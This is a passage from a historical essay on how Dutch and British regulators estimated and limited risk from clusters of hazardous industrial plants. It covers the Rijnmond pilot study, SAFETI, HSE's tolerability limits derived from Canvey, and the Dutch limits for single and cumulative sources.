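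They then used physical models to calculate how quickly the substance would escape and evaporate, and how far the cloud would travel. The result depends on the weather, because wind and turbulence dilute a cloud. A flammable cloud burns only if something ignites it, and where it ignites determines who is inside the flames.

Cox and Comer, in *Development of Low-Cost Risk Analysis Methods for Process Plant* (1982), later set out this part of the calculation as a formula. Cox had already co-written a conference paper on the pilot. For a cloud that ignites at the nth possible ignition point in its path, the frequency is

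F = F_e × P_w × (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − P_n−1) × P_n,

where F_e is the frequency of the release, P_w is the probability of that weather and wind direction, and each P with a number is the probability that the cloud ignites when it reaches that point. The terms in brackets are needed because the cloud must pass all the earlier points without catching fire. If the release happens once in 10,000 years, the wind and weather occur 5 per cent of the time and each ignition point has a 20 per cent chance of igniting the cloud, then ignition at the third point has a frequency of 0.64 per million years.

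For each outcome, the analysts estimated the number of deaths by comparing the affected area with where people lived and worked. This required further assumptions about how much exposure would kill someone. For explosions, Cremer and Warner assumed that everyone indoors would die wherever the blast pressure exceeded 0.3 bar. For chlorine, they used a US Coast Guard equation that converts the concentration of gas and the length of exposure into a probability of death. Harris and Roodbol, in *A Risk Assessment Model Applied to Transportation Problems*, report that in most later checks against real accidents, this equation predicted too many deaths.

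Repeating the calculation for all the failures, weather conditions and ignition points gave risk contours and FN curves. The report also gave average deaths per year, separately for employees and the surrounding population. These averages are easy to compare and add, but they don't show how large the accidents are. An average of 0.01 deaths a year could mean one death every 100 years or an accident that kills 100 people every 10,000 years.

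### How far the figures could be trusted

The Rijnmond Public Authority asked Battelle, a research institute in Germany, to check the work. In the authority's *Review of Specific Calculation Methods for the Rijnmond Safety Study*, Battelle's reviewers agreed with most of the models and how Cremer and Warner had applied them, but concluded that the consultants had underestimated the overall uncertainty.

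They objected to the omission of two accidents that might add significantly to the total risk. In one, a tank of acrylonitrile or LNG fails at the same time as its bund, the wall that is supposed to contain a spill. This would be extremely rare if the two failed independently, but a common cause could break both. In the other, acrylonitrile polymerises in the tank (its molecules join into long chains) and the tank ruptures.

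Most of their other corrections would have reduced the estimated harm. They wanted leaks in which liquid and vapour escape together to be calculated with a different model, which would often predict smaller consequences. They also wanted the calculations to account for the local terrain, which usually limits how far liquids and heavy gases spread, and for the chance that people would smell a toxic gas in time to escape. Because some corrections would have raised the estimates and others would have lowered them, nobody could correct the results by multiplying them all by the same factor.

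The chlorine results had another weakness. Experiments had validated the model for heavy gas clouds only down to the concentrations at which flammable gases stop burning, but chlorine is still poisonous at lower concentrations. In this study, the problem affected only the worst chlorine accident, the rupture of a tank.

Cox and Comer report that the final figures were generally thought accurate to within a factor of ten, and in some cases perhaps only to within a factor of a hundred. A calculated risk of 10 in a million could therefore mean a true risk anywhere from 1 to 100 in a million, or in a bad case from 0.1 to 1,000. With errors this large, nobody could be confident that a cluster with a calculated total of 16 was over a limit of 10.

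Assessing more plants would not necessarily make the total more accurate. Independent errors partly cancel in a sum, but analysts who use the same failure rates and gas models for every plant will repeat many errors. If a shared failure rate is too low by a factor of three, the part of the total that depends on it will be too low by the same factor.

Shared errors have less effect on comparisons between plants. Cox and Comer thought the results were good enough to distinguish between types of plant with different degrees of hazard, and to compare industrial risks broadly with other risks. Such results are much more useful for deciding which plant to improve first than for enforcing a precise limit on a cluster.

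The chemical companies had co-operated in the pilot, but according to Ale they refused to pay towards further development of the methods because they did not want to help build weapons for the "enemy". They objected to how authorities might use the calculations, since a regulator that could estimate risk itself would depend less on a company's assurances.

### Making an assessment of the whole area affordable

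The authority was also compiling an inventory of every installation in Rijnmond that could cause a major accident, a project known as IGOR. It still wanted to know the risk from the whole industrial complex, but the pilot had shown that the classical method was far too laborious for so many plants. The IGOR steering committee therefore oversaw a study by Cox and Comer, at the consultancy Technica, of methods that required less work.

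They estimated the work for each "unit", meaning a distinct section of a plant, such as a group of storage spheres. The table's last column applies their estimates to an imaginary area with 1,000 units.

| Method | Person-days to set up | Person-days per unit | Total for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full classical analysis | 0 | 25 | 25,000 |
| Simplified classical, grouping similar failures | 180 | 3.5 | 3,680 |
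| Simplified classical, using standard failures | 190 | 2.6 | 2,790 |
| Full parametric | 350 | 2.2 | 2,550 |
| Two-parameter | 180 | 1.3 | 1,480 |

At 220 working days a year, the full analysis would take one person about 114 years. The simplified classical method with standard failures would take less than 13 years, and would save time with as few as nine units. The figures per unit assume experienced analysts, so the first plants would take longer.

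The simplified classical method still modelled individual failures, but a computer would do most of the calculations. Analysts would calculate the consequences of a set of standard releases once, in every kind of weather. For each possible failure at a real plant, they would make one quick calculation, such as how far the vapour would travel in standard weather, and use the result to match the failure to the nearest standard release. The computer would then add up the frequencies of all failures matched to the same release and combine the totals with local data on weather, population and ignition sources.

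The two-parameter method did not model separate failures at all. It described how the risk from a unit falls with distance D as

R(D) = R(0) × f(D/D_max).

Here R(0) is the risk at the centre of the unit, which depends mainly on how often the unit fails. D_max is the distance at which the risk reaches zero, which depends on how much of a hazardous substance the unit contains and how dangerous that substance is. The function f describes how the risk declines between the centre and D_max. Analysts could estimate R(0) and D_max from a plant's basic features, then overlay the results for different units to map the whole area.

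Cox and Comer recommended the simplified classical method for particular plants or complexes, and thought it would be only slightly less accurate than a full analysis. The two-parameter method was less accurate, but good enough for ranking hazards or surveying a very large number of plants. They advised against the full parametric method, which used more parameters, because it would be expensive to develop and people without technical training might not believe results from a model that did not represent real accidents.

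In Cox and Comer's flowchart for the simplified classical method, the computer works through every failure in a unit, every unit in a plant and every plant in the area, adding each result to the same risk map and FN curve. It can print results for each unit and plant along the way, and it finishes by printing the results for all the plants together. An authority would have both the total risk and each plant's contribution, which it would need if it wanted to divide a limit among several firms. They did not discuss how to divide it.

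The flowchart has no step for domino effects, and every failure in it starts at the unit that fails. The frequency of small breaks includes some damage from outside impacts, but it is an average that doesn't depend on what is nearby. A Rijnmond total calculated this way could therefore have covered far more plants than the Canvey study and still left out domino effects, which HSE's team had included.

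Cox and Comer tried to account for bad management. Average failure rates include accidents caused by human error, but some plants are run much better than others. They proposed that inspectors visit each plant and score it on matters such as training, maintenance records and the condition of its instruments. The score would raise or lower all the plant's failure frequencies by the same factor. They warned that management can change greatly during a plant's life, so inspectors would have to repeat the visits often. Canvey's gas terminal had broken alarms in 1980, for example, so a good score from two years earlier would have been badly out of date.

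### Was there ever a total for the area?

The Dutch environment ministry took over developing computer methods at the authority's suggestion. This work produced SAFETI, a program that calculates risk contours and FN curves. Harris and Roodbol confirm that the ministry and Rijnmond's environmental agency, DCMR, wanted methods that could assess the whole inventory of hazardous materials in the area.

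In the mid-1980s they described using SAFETI to study a smaller problem, the transport of ammonia and chlorine through Rijnmond by ship, barge, road, rail and pipeline. About 154,000 tonnes of chlorine a year travelled by rail. The trains ran only between midnight and 6 a.m., at no more than 60 kilometres an hour, and no other train could move nearby while they passed. The program divided the area into squares 100 metres wide and calculated the risk in each. Risk was generally highest around crossings and marshalling yards and on the inside of major bends in the track.

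Harris and Roodbol explain that the risks from the two substances could be added because residents faced both, and that the authority could see how much each substance and each form of transport contributed to the total. This added up risks across an area, but only for two substances in transit. Nobody appears to have published a similar total for all of Rijnmond's fixed plants.

The regional authority did not last much longer, although DCMR continued after it ended. The Dutch parliament was considering a bill to abolish the authority in 1985–86 (Tweede Kamer, *Intrekking van de Wet Openbaar Lichaam Rijnmond*), and the main part of the authority's archive dates from 1965 to 1987 (Bink, 1987, *Inventaris van het archief van het Openbaar Lichaam Rijnmond*).

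Canvey therefore had a rough estimate of the cluster's total risk, which Rijnmond lacked despite its better-developed methods. HSE's figures also informed decisions about particular firms, while the Rijnmond pilot mainly showed that the calculations were feasible. The committee's discussions made clear that calculating a risk is not enough to decide whether people should accept it, and this prompted Dutch research into how people perceive risk.

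### What lasted

SAFETI became part of Dutch regulation. According to *Consequence study SAFETI-NL 8*, from the national public health institute RIVM, the risks from firms and pipelines handling hazardous substances must be calculated with the Dutch version, SAFETI-NL. Authorities use the results when they grant permits and decide where people may build.

The failure frequencies from the pilot, a test on six installations, also lasted and were still helping to determine official risk estimates more than twenty years later. *Guidelines for quantitative risk assessment* (Uijt de Haag and Ale, 2005), the standard Dutch manual known as the Purple Book, traces its frequencies for fixed installations to the COVO study. According to its preface, newer studies had found different and mostly higher figures for some types of failure, and further research would follow. The text dates from 1999 and was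 left unchanged in the 2005 edition.

If the same frequencies are used everywhere, no firm can lower its share of the combined risk by choosing more favourable data. But any mistake in those frequencies then affects the estimate for every plant. The data behind the early frequencies were sparse, and analysts had to use their own judgement to extend them to other equipment.

Dutch experience also influenced a United Nations programme on large industrial areas. UNIDO's *Procedural Guide for Integrated Health and Environmental Risk Assessment and Safety Management* recommends studying the cumulative effects of all the industries in a region, including transport and waste, and warns that an accident at one installation can destroy many others nearby. Its advice on organising such a study draws on information from E. Blokker of DCMR, who co-wrote the 1980 paper on the pilot with Cox.

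The same programme produced a quick method for ranking risks in places with too many plants to analyse in detail. D. van den Brand had devised the first version for the province of South Holland, which includes Rijnmond. The Dutch research organisation TNO (1989) published a guide for setting priorities in local emergency planning. IAEA's *Manual for the classification and prioritization of risks due to major accidents* (1996) then brought the method to an international audience.

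To estimate the deaths from an accident, the user multiplies the affected area by the population density, then corrects for where people live and how well they could protect themselves. If a toxic cloud covers half a square kilometre with 4,000 people per square kilometre, and the corrections reduce the result to a tenth, the estimate is 200 deaths. The user then estimates the accident's frequency from average accident rates, adjusted for factors such as safety systems and how often the plant loads and unloads. Finally, the user plots each activity on a grid of frequency against deaths, and those in the worst part of the grid get a detailed study first.

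The method is fast because its assumptions are crude. It assumes that everyone inside the affected area dies, everyone outside it is unharmed, and the weather is average. Its categories can be a factor of ten apart. The IAEA manual therefore allows the results to be used only for relative comparisons, not to judge whether a plant is safe or to test its risk against a limit. The manual says a cumulative assessment should ideally be based on a detailed analysis of every facility, but that time and money often prevent this. An authority with fifty plants could use the manual to decide which to study first, but not to find out whether their combined risk exceeded a limit.

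## How Britain turned the Canvey result into a limit for each site, 1988 to the present

By 1981 HSE had estimated the risk from the whole cluster of hazardous plants at Canvey, which nobody did for Rijnmond. It had no numerical standard for judging Canvey when it made the estimate. Over the next twenty years, British regulators turned the Canvey figure into a standard, which they applied to nuclear reactors, then to ports, and finally to any large chemical site. They ended up using a figure for the combined risk from seven operators as the limit for a single operator.

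### A limit for a family of reactors

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the planning inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that Parliament and the public could debate them. HSE responded with the first edition of its tolerability document in 1988. It revised the document in 1992, after Michael Barnes ran the inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point.

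HSE judged the risk of accidents that might kill hundreds of people by comparing them with disasters the country already guarded against. At Canvey, improvements had reduced the chance of a major accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 per year. The specification for the Thames Barrier required the chance of a freak tide flowing over it to be less than 1 in 1,000 per year. HSE at first suggested that the Barrier's figure of 1 in 1,000 was perhaps the most that people would tolerate for a disaster of this kind, and that the country should aim for Canvey's 1 in 5,000 or better. It added that society might reasonably demand a lower risk where it had some choice, as with nuclear power.

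Reactors were hard to compare with Canvey because most deaths from a nuclear accident would be from cancer many years later, the contamination could make land unusable, and people may dread radiation more than fire. HSE judged a nuclear accident causing 100 to 1,000 immediate or eventual deaths roughly equivalent to the hypothetical accident at Canvey.

HSE then had to decide whether to count reactors singly or together. It accepted that the risk from "the whole family of plants" was what mattered, because any of them could have the accident. In 1988 it had therefore said that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, anywhere in a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable.

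Even this limit covered only a hypothetical future programme, not the total nuclear risk to people in Britain. In 1992 the country had about 35 working reactors of various designs, and HSE treated their risk as already accepted by the people exposed to it. The limit also could not include French reactors, although an accident at some of them could affect southern Britain.

In 1992 HSE gave up the programme limit. It still thought there was a maximum number of reactors that people could tolerate, but saw no way to derive that number from risk estimates. Nobody knew how safe future designs would be, and decisions on new stations would come one at a time, possibly on proposals from competing utilities. Any judgement about the combined risk would depend on a very broad estimate and on how much society valued nuclear power compared with alternatives such as burning more fossil fuel. HSE decided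 to bear all this in mind but to limit the risk of a major accident at any one plant. It gave no figure for the new limit when it announced the change.

A maximum number of reactors would have been unstable, because HSE's estimate of the risk from each one changed. In 1988 HSE thought that 20 modern reactors had about a tenth of Canvey's chance of a comparable accident, which works out at 1 in a million per year for each reactor. On that estimate, the programme limit would have allowed 100 reactors. By 1992 HSE was taking more account of human error, and thought that between 20 and 50 reactors would match Canvey. That is 4 to 10 in a million per year for each reactor, so the same limit would have allowed only 10 to 25.

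However, a limit for each plant depends on the same uncertain estimates. The main difference is that a limit on the total has to be shared among companies that apply at different times. A regulator could keep a running total and compare each application with what was left, but the early applicants might use up the allowance. A limit for each plant avoids that dispute by letting the total grow. If each reactor could have a risk of 5 in a million, 20 of them would use up the 1988 programme limit and 40 would reach twice that limit. Whoever ruled on the fortieth application would have to notice this without a rule requiring them to check the total.

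### Ports and the risk per tonne

The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances used the Canvey figure differently in its 1991 study of dangerous cargoes in ports and on roads and railways. It needed a standard for accidents that could kill many people. G. E. Williamson, then HSE's chief inspector of explosives, wrote in *Risks from the Transport of Explosives* (1992) that the committee started from a "Canvey point" of 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 per year and drew a line through it with a slope of −1 on the FN graph, giving the equation F = 0.1/N. The committee treated risks above the line as intolerable if they were concentrated in one locality, and risks a thousand times lower than the line as negligible.

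The committee had changed the Canvey figure in two ways, one of which was to replace 1,500 casualties with 500 deaths. The figures are equivalent if one casualty in three dies, but HSE's summary of the study gives no conversion. Connor's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* reported that HSE's director, John Rimington, had told reporters the Canvey accident would kill 1,500 people. If Rimington was right, the committee had made the standard three times stricter.

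The other change was to treat 1 in 5,000 as the limit of what was tolerable, whereas HSE's tolerability document made it a level to aim for. The committee reasoned that public inquiries and debates in Parliament had examined the risk at Canvey and found it only just tolerable. That reading is generous, because ministers had let the plants keep running while they considered whether to close the gas terminal, which is much weaker than ruling that the total risk was tolerable.

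Still, the committee kept the most important feature of the Canvey estimate, its description of the risk to a community from everything nearby. HSE explained that one test for road and rail applied the Canvey line to a major route or to the whole national trade in one substance, to ensure that nobody near such a route faced a higher societal risk than the people of Canvey.

The committee also wanted to know whether a port was risky for the amount of cargo it handled. It divided Canvey's limit by the tonnage of dangerous substances handled there, then multiplied the result by another port's tonnage:

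local scrutiny level = Canvey limit × (tonnes handled at the port ÷ tonnes handled at Canvey).

A port that handled a fifth of Canvey's tonnage would have a scrutiny level of 1 in 25,000 per year for 500 deaths. If its actual risk was 1 in 10,000, it would be within the limit for a locality but two and a half times as risky per tonne as Canvey. The committee thought a port near or above its scrutiny level deserved a special study to make sure it was taking every reasonably practicable precaution. A port with three times Canvey's tonnage would have a scrutiny level of 3 in 5,000. That is above the intolerable line, so the committee would use the line instead.

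This was the nearest any British rule came to giving each source a proportional share of a total. The scrutiny level is proportional to tonnage, so if two companies each handled half of a port's cargo, each would get half of the port's level, and a merger would not change the total. The method therefore avoids the inconsistency that Evans and Verlander complained of, while the fixed line still protects the people around a very large port.

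But the committee applied the method to ports and national trade, and did not use it to divide a port's level among the firms there. Exceeding the level led to a study but did not oblige anyone to cut their risk. Tonnage is also a crude measure, since a tonne of chlorine and a tonne of petrol threaten different numbers of people. A port could also raise its own level by handling more cargo. The committee calculated a level for the whole country as well, but could not decide whether a national risk above it would be intolerable.

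None of the risks in the study was intolerable, though few were negligible. Williamson also reported a side effect of controlling ports individually. HSE's licensing had generally greatly reduced the quantity of explosives each port could handle, which caused problems further back in the supply chain that might affect safety there.

### The 2001 limit for a single activity

In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE kept the frequency of 1 in 5,000 but applied it to a much smaller accident. It treated an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency was higher than that.

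| Document | Accident | Yearly chance | What the figure applied to | Its role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerability document, 1992 edition | Over 1,500 casualties | 1 in 5,000 | The Canvey cluster | Level to aim for |
| Transport study, 1991 | 500 deaths | 1 in 5,000 | A port or other locality | Upper limit |
| *Reducing risks, protecting people*, 2001 | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | A single major industrial activity | Upper limit |

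The 1991 line allows an accident killing 50 people once in 500 years. The 2001 limit is ten times stricter, allowing it once in 5,000 years. It is also ten times stricter for larger accidents if, like the 1991 line, it has a slope of −1. HSE later assumed this slope in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major-accident sites. With that slope, the 2001 limit allows an accident killing 500 people once in 50,000 years.

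HSE did not explain the tenfold change when it set out the new limit. It wrote that the criteria came from the risk society had tolerated at Canvey, and that the transport committee had endorsed the limit, although the committee's number was ten times more lenient. There are two possible reasons for the change, though HSE gave neither. The first is that HSE aimed the 2001 limit particularly at hazards that people had some choice about accepting, and it had argued in 1992 that choice could justify a lower risk. The second is that a single site should be allowed less risk than a whole locality.

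The limit now applied to a different unit, the single major industrial activity, which HSE defined as one whose risk is assessed as a whole. Its examples were a cross-country pipeline, a railway line carrying dangerous goods, and all the chemical units that one company controls in one location or that stand within a site boundary. Several firms inside one boundary could arguably count as a single activity, and HSE also referred to a "site or complex" next to a housing estate. But the seven operators in the Canvey study had separate sites spread over nine miles, so the most natural reading of the definition would give each its own limit.

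### What the new limit allows at a place like Canvey

Suppose each of those seven operators is exactly at the 2001 limit and that the limit has a slope of −1. The frequencies below are per million years.

| | Accidents killing 50 or more | Accidents killing 500 or more |
|---|---|---|
| One site at the 2001 limit | 200 | 20 |
| Seven sites at the 2001 limit | 1,400 | 140 |
| The 1991 limit for a locality | 2,000 | 200 |

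An accident killing at least 50 people would happen somewhere in the cluster about once in 700 years, seven times as often as HSE would tolerate from one company, but the cluster would still be within the 1991 limit for a locality. Because the 2001 limit for one site is a tenth of the 1991 limit, ten neighbouring sites could each reach it without together exceeding the 1991 limit, whether or not HSE intended this. The 2001 rule is therefore stricter than the one it replaced for a small cluster. An eleventh site at the 2001 limit would take the cluster over the 1991 limit, and checking each activity separately would not reveal this.

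Canvey itself would have failed the standard that HSE derived from it. On the transport committee's reading, the cluster could be expected to have 200 accidents per million years that killed 500 or more people, ten times the 2001 limit of 20 for a single activity. Even if the limit had been applied to each operator separately, at least one of the seven sites would have exceeded it, because seven sites that met it could contribute at most 140 such accidents. The most likely one is the gas terminal, whose share would have been about 67 if it still accounted for about a third of the total.

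The limit on individual risk also fails to cap the total from several plants. HSE took 1 in 1,000 per year as the highest risk that most workers should bear and divided it by ten for the public. It applied the resulting limit of 1 in 10,000 to "any single large scale hazardous plant". A person living among ten plants, each at the limit, would therefore face a risk of 1 in 1,000, the same as the maximum for most workers. Barnes had proposed 1 in 100,000 for the public, which HSE adopted as a benchmark for new nuclear stations but not for industry in general.

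In practice a total as high as 1 in 1,000 is unlikely, because operators must also reduce their risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE said in 2001 that its individual limits "rarely bite", since most industries keep risks well below them. When HSE checked sites against the societal limit, it found that this limit was a more serious constraint.

Companies do divide a total risk target among the sources of risk on their own sites. Engineers often assess one accident scenario at a time, such as the overfilling of a particular tank, and need a target for it that leaves room for the others. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe the usual rule of thumb, which is to divide the site's target by ten on the assumption that ten similar accidents may be possible there. They start from the 2001 limit, which,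 when extended with a slope of −1, allows an accident with one death once in 100 years. For an existing site they aim ten times lower, in the middle of the tolerable range. They then divide by ten again to allow for the other scenarios, which gives 1 in 10,000 per year. They admit that this second factor is very generic and will often be wrong. It also makes no allowance for accidents at the firm next door, which may threaten the same people.

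### Planning advice, one case at a time

HSE also influences risk by advising on new buildings near hazardous sites. Preventing a new housing estate costs much less than altering an existing plant, so HSE applies far lower limits to new development than to the plants themselves. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) shows the usual zones around an installation. The inner zone ends where the yearly chance of receiving a dangerous dose falls to 10 in a million, the middle zone at 1 in a million, and the outer zone at 0.3 in a million.

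*Pipelines Risk Assessment in the HSE* (Harper, 2025) sets out HSE's advice in a grid, by zone and by who will use the building. HSE advises against ordinary public uses only in the inner zone, against buildings for vulnerable people in the inner and middle zones, and against very large and sensitive developments in all three zones.

Zones drawn separately for each installation can miss a high total risk. If three installations each impose a risk of 4 in a million on a plot of land, the plot is in the middle zone of all three, and HSE would not object to a few ordinary houses there. The total of 12 in a million would put it in an inner zone, where HSE would object. Harper lists a rule for places with more than one hazard, but it would catch this case only if it added the risks. Choosing the strictest of the three separate answers would still produce no objection.

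Risk to a community can also build up as more buildings go up around a site. O'Donnell explained that HSE's advice took no account of how many people already lived nearby. HSE had recognised the problem in 1992. It had assessed more than 5,000 cases in 15 years. Each would have added very little to national risk, but together they would eventually have added a significant amount if uncontrolled. HSE sometimes calculated the local societal risk before and after a development, but it had no limit to compare the results with.

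Some measures of societal risk make it easier to win approval for a large scheme by splitting it up. If a measure gives large accidents extra weight by squaring the number of deaths, a scheme that exposes 100 people scores 10,000. Ten schemes that each expose 10 people score only 1,000 in total when HSE considers them separately, even though one gas cloud could reach all ten. O'Donnell warned that such "salami slicing" could make decisions inconsistent.

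### The unfinished policy on societal risk

Between 2001 and 2004 HSE used information from operators to estimate the societal risk around every site covered by the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations, which implement European major-accident law. O'Donnell reports that about 50 of roughly 1,400 sites exceeded the criterion of 50 people harmed once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Progress with societal risk around onshore, non-nuclear major hazards* (2009) puts the number that probably needed new policies at about 55. Both counts include only sites that exceeded the limit on their own, so a cluster of sites just under it would not have been counted, however high their combined risk.

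In 2007 the government asked whether operators and planners should start taking societal risk into account. According to HSE's *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk*, the government received 94 replies. Of the 77 that answered the question about operators, 91 per cent thought operators should consider societal risk when choosing precautions. Support for planners considering it was even higher.

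The harder question was who should pay if new buildings raised the risk. Most respondents wanted whoever caused the increase to pay for the extra precautions, which meant the operator if the site changed and the developer if more people moved in. Industry thought it unfair to charge operators for the decisions of planners and builders. Charging whoever raises the risk is simple for a single new factory or estate, but it makes nobody responsible for a total risk that is already too high. In a cluster, it also makes the latest arrival pay for precautions that would have been unnecessary without the others.

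The subject had become urgent by then because the Buncefield fuel depot at Hemel Hempstead had exploded on 11 December 2005, severely damaging buildings nearby. Houses and businesses had grown up around the depot over some 40 years. In *Recommendations on land use planning and the control of societal risk* (2008), the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board proposed that planning decisions take account of how many people were around a site and where they were. It wanted HSE to develop limits on societal risk that the country could agree on, and to replace the generic method for fuel stores with a detailed risk assessment of each site. It also expected that past development had already left some places with a worrying level of risk, and wanted a specific response for each.

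HSE started trials in three volunteer planning areas containing seven major-hazard sites. It tested FN curves and maps of expected deaths in each hectare, and calculated the risk for both the existing population and the population after planned development. A map of expected deaths could in principle combine the risks from several operators, because it shows the harm at each place. O'Donnell wrote that HSE planned to bring in the new approach in 2010/11, if other departments agreed.

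The national limits did not follow. Nine years later, Stanley and colleagues found that HSE had published no further criteria for societal risk and that there was still no agreement to use local societal risk in planning. They noted that the chemical industry worried that strict criteria would put British firms at a disadvantage abroad. HSE adopted a special planning procedure for fuel depots like Buncefield, but its *Land use planning advice around large scale petrol storage sites* applies it only to new developments.

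HSE also did not enforce the 2001 limit. In its 2012 guidance for inspectors, since withdrawn, HSE stated that its policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. It encouraged operators to adopt cheap precautions voluntarily and hoped for larger reductions when old plants were replaced. The graph in the guidance labelled societal risk above the limit "highly uncomfortable", whereas the 2001 document had called it intolerable.

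Under the same guidance, how much an operator must spend on a precaution depends on its own level of risk. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, then multiplied this by a factor that rose with the risk, perhaps as high as 10 near the limit. Suppose a precaution would prevent 0.3 expected deaths over its lifetime, a benefit of about £500,000. At a factor of 2, the operator could refuse to spend more than £1 million, while at a factor of 10 it might have to spend up to £5 million. A firm whose own risk was modest would use a low factor even if its neighbours had brought the total risk close to the limit.

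### Operators and their neighbours under the present rules

The operator of a site in the highest category must still estimate how many people an accident there could harm. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, a page updated in February 2024, tells assessors to expect estimates of the deaths and injuries from representative accidents, on and off the site. Operators had been reluctant to supply these because the reports go on a public register, but HSE's solicitors advised that it could legally insist. HSE wanted the numbers partly because the possibility of killing many people at once should affect how much an operator spends on safety. But each report covers only one operator's site, so the same housing estate can appear in several reports without anyone adding up the risks to its residents.

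HSE still only advises on planning decisions. According to its *About land use planning*, the local authority should give safety great weight but must balance it against the needs of industry and the community. In 2025 HSE decided to keep the principles of its tolerability framework, which left the limits for single plants and activities in place. Ireland's regulator, by contrast, gives cumulative risk its own section in draft planning guidance, HSA's *Guidance on Technical Land Use Planning Advice* (2026).

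The COMAH Regulations require the regulator to designate sites as a domino group where their closeness could make a major accident more likely or more serious. Operators in the group must exchange information so that each can take account of the overall hazard in its safety report and emergency plans, and they must co-operate in informing the public. These duties help to correct the error of leaving out accidents that start at a neighbouring site, but they do not set a limit on the group's combined risk or divide such a limit among the operators.

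A domino group also doesn't necessarily include every site that threatens the same people. Two chlorine stores on opposite sides of a town may be too far apart for either to make an accident at the other more likely or more serious, but a leak from either could still reach a family living between them.

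## Dutch limits for one source and for all sources together, 1985 to 2004

British regulators ended up limiting each hazardous site separately. The Dutch government was more ambitious at first. In the 1980s it set a limit on the risk that any one source could impose on a person, and a second limit, ten times higher, on the risk from all sources together. The Dutch limits that became binding law in 2004 did not include the second one.

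### How petroleum gas led to numerical limits

Ale, who worked on Dutch risk policy from its early years, traces the limits to a problem with liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). Before the 1973 oil crisis, oil exporters burned off propane and butane that the oil companies did not want to buy. Afterwards they charged the companies for these gases too, so the companies looked for buyers for them. LPG carried less tax than petrol, and applications to open LPG filling stations rose sharply. In December 1978 a road tanker caught fire and exploded at a filling station in Wijchen. The driver's quick reaction prevented any casualties, but earlier that year a tanker explosion at Los Alfaques in Spain had killed more than 200 people.

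The chief inspector of environmental protection responded with a table of distances. It allowed no buildings within 25 metres of a station's tank or filling point, and at most two houses between 25 and 50 metres. It set no restrictions beyond 150 metres. An official could apply these rules with a map, without estimating how likely an accident was.

In 1980 the cabinet expanded a working committee's job to include planning how the country should land, store, transport and use LPG. The committee set out to compare the safety of the alternatives, which always included doing nothing. If safety were the only criterion, doing nothing could easily win. The committee could approve anything else only by accepting some remaining risk. A case in 1981 showed how this might work. An American company in Bergen op Zoom could survive only if the authorities accepted its remaining risk, and they reached an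 arrangement using methods like those of the Rijnmond pilot study.

The committee's chairman, Gruijters, then asked whether the search for safer alternatives could stop at some point. Answering this required a general standard, so ministers put numerical limits on individual and societal risk into the LPG policy they sent to Parliament in February 1984. About 800 filling stations exceeded the limits, but the government dealt with only 204 because it lacked the money for the rest.

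Ministers next extended the approach to other hazards. A preliminary version appeared in 1985 with an environmental policy programme. The full version, "Premises for Risk Management", went to Parliament in 1989 as an appendix to the National Environment Plan (Health Council of the Netherlands, *Not all risk are equal*, 1995). According to Ale, officials wanted government agencies to express different risks in comparable terms. They also hoped that limits agreed in Parliament would end the long legal disputes between residents and firms over each permit.

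### Two limits, ten times apart

In an appendix to a 1985 policy document, the Dutch government set a maximum risk of death of 1 in a million per year for accidents at one industrial installation, and 1 in 100,000 per year for all installations together. The government applied the same limits to radiation in its 1989 policy and in a 1990 companion document on radiation. *Principles of radiological protection* (1994), by the Health Council of the Netherlands, includes the government's original reasons for the two limits.

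| | One source | All sources together |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death per year | 1 in a million | 10 in a million |
| Equivalent lifetime risk from radiation | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Equivalent radiation dose per year | 0.04 millisievert | 0.4 millisievert |

To justify the lower limit, the government pointed to the death rate among 12- to 16-year-olds, which was the lowest of any age group in the Netherlands at about 1 in 10,000 per year. An installation at the limit would add 1 per cent to that rate. For the higher limit, the government pointed to the existing limit on the public's exposure to radiation, 1 millisievert per year. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, had estimated in 1977 that a dose of 1 sievert gives a person about a 1 in 100 chance of fatal cancer. A dose of 1 millisievert therefore carries a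 risk of about 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.

Neither argument involves counting sources, so the factor of ten between the limits was not an estimate of how many plants might surround a house. In the radiation policy, however, the government set the limit for one source by dividing the limit for all sources by ten. According to the Health Council, this was supposed to guarantee that nobody's total risk would exceed the higher limit. The guarantee fails for anyone exposed to more than ten sources at their limit, since twelve, for example, would give a total of 12 in a million.

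A rule based on the actual number of sources would limit each of n sources to 10/n in a million, so four sources could have 2.5 each and twenty could have 0.5 each. The Dutch rule gave every source a tenth of the total, however many there were. This left most of the allowance unused in places with few sources, and more than ten sources could together exceed the total. But the rule was simple for operators, who could work out their own limits without knowing anything about their neighbours and did not have to give up part of them when another firm arrived.

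ICRP recommended a total limit of 1 millisievert per year for all the activities it covered, and told national authorities to set a lower limit for each broad category, leaving enough room for the others. These limits could differ, so an activity where radiation was easy to control might get a smaller share than one where it was not. The Health Council considered this more flexible than the Dutch rule. It is also harder for the authorities, who have to decide how large a share each activity should get.

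As another safeguard against accumulating risks, the Dutch government defined a "negligible" level at 1 per cent of the maximum for each source. Three environment ministry officials, Guinée, van der Zandt and van Leeuwen, explained in *Risicobeleid als basis voor normstelling in Nederland* (1993) that the gap between the two levels allowed for uncertainty and for the exposure of people, plants and animals to several substances at once. A hundred sources at the negligible level would together impose as much risk as one source at the maximum.

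Under the original radiation policy, new activities had to start at or below the negligible level and existing ones had to reach it eventually. After debates in Parliament, the government abolished the level in 1993 for both radiation and industrial accidents. Operators still had to reduce their risks as far as they reasonably could, but no longer had to reach a fixed level of one hundredth of the maximum.

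### A study that added the sources

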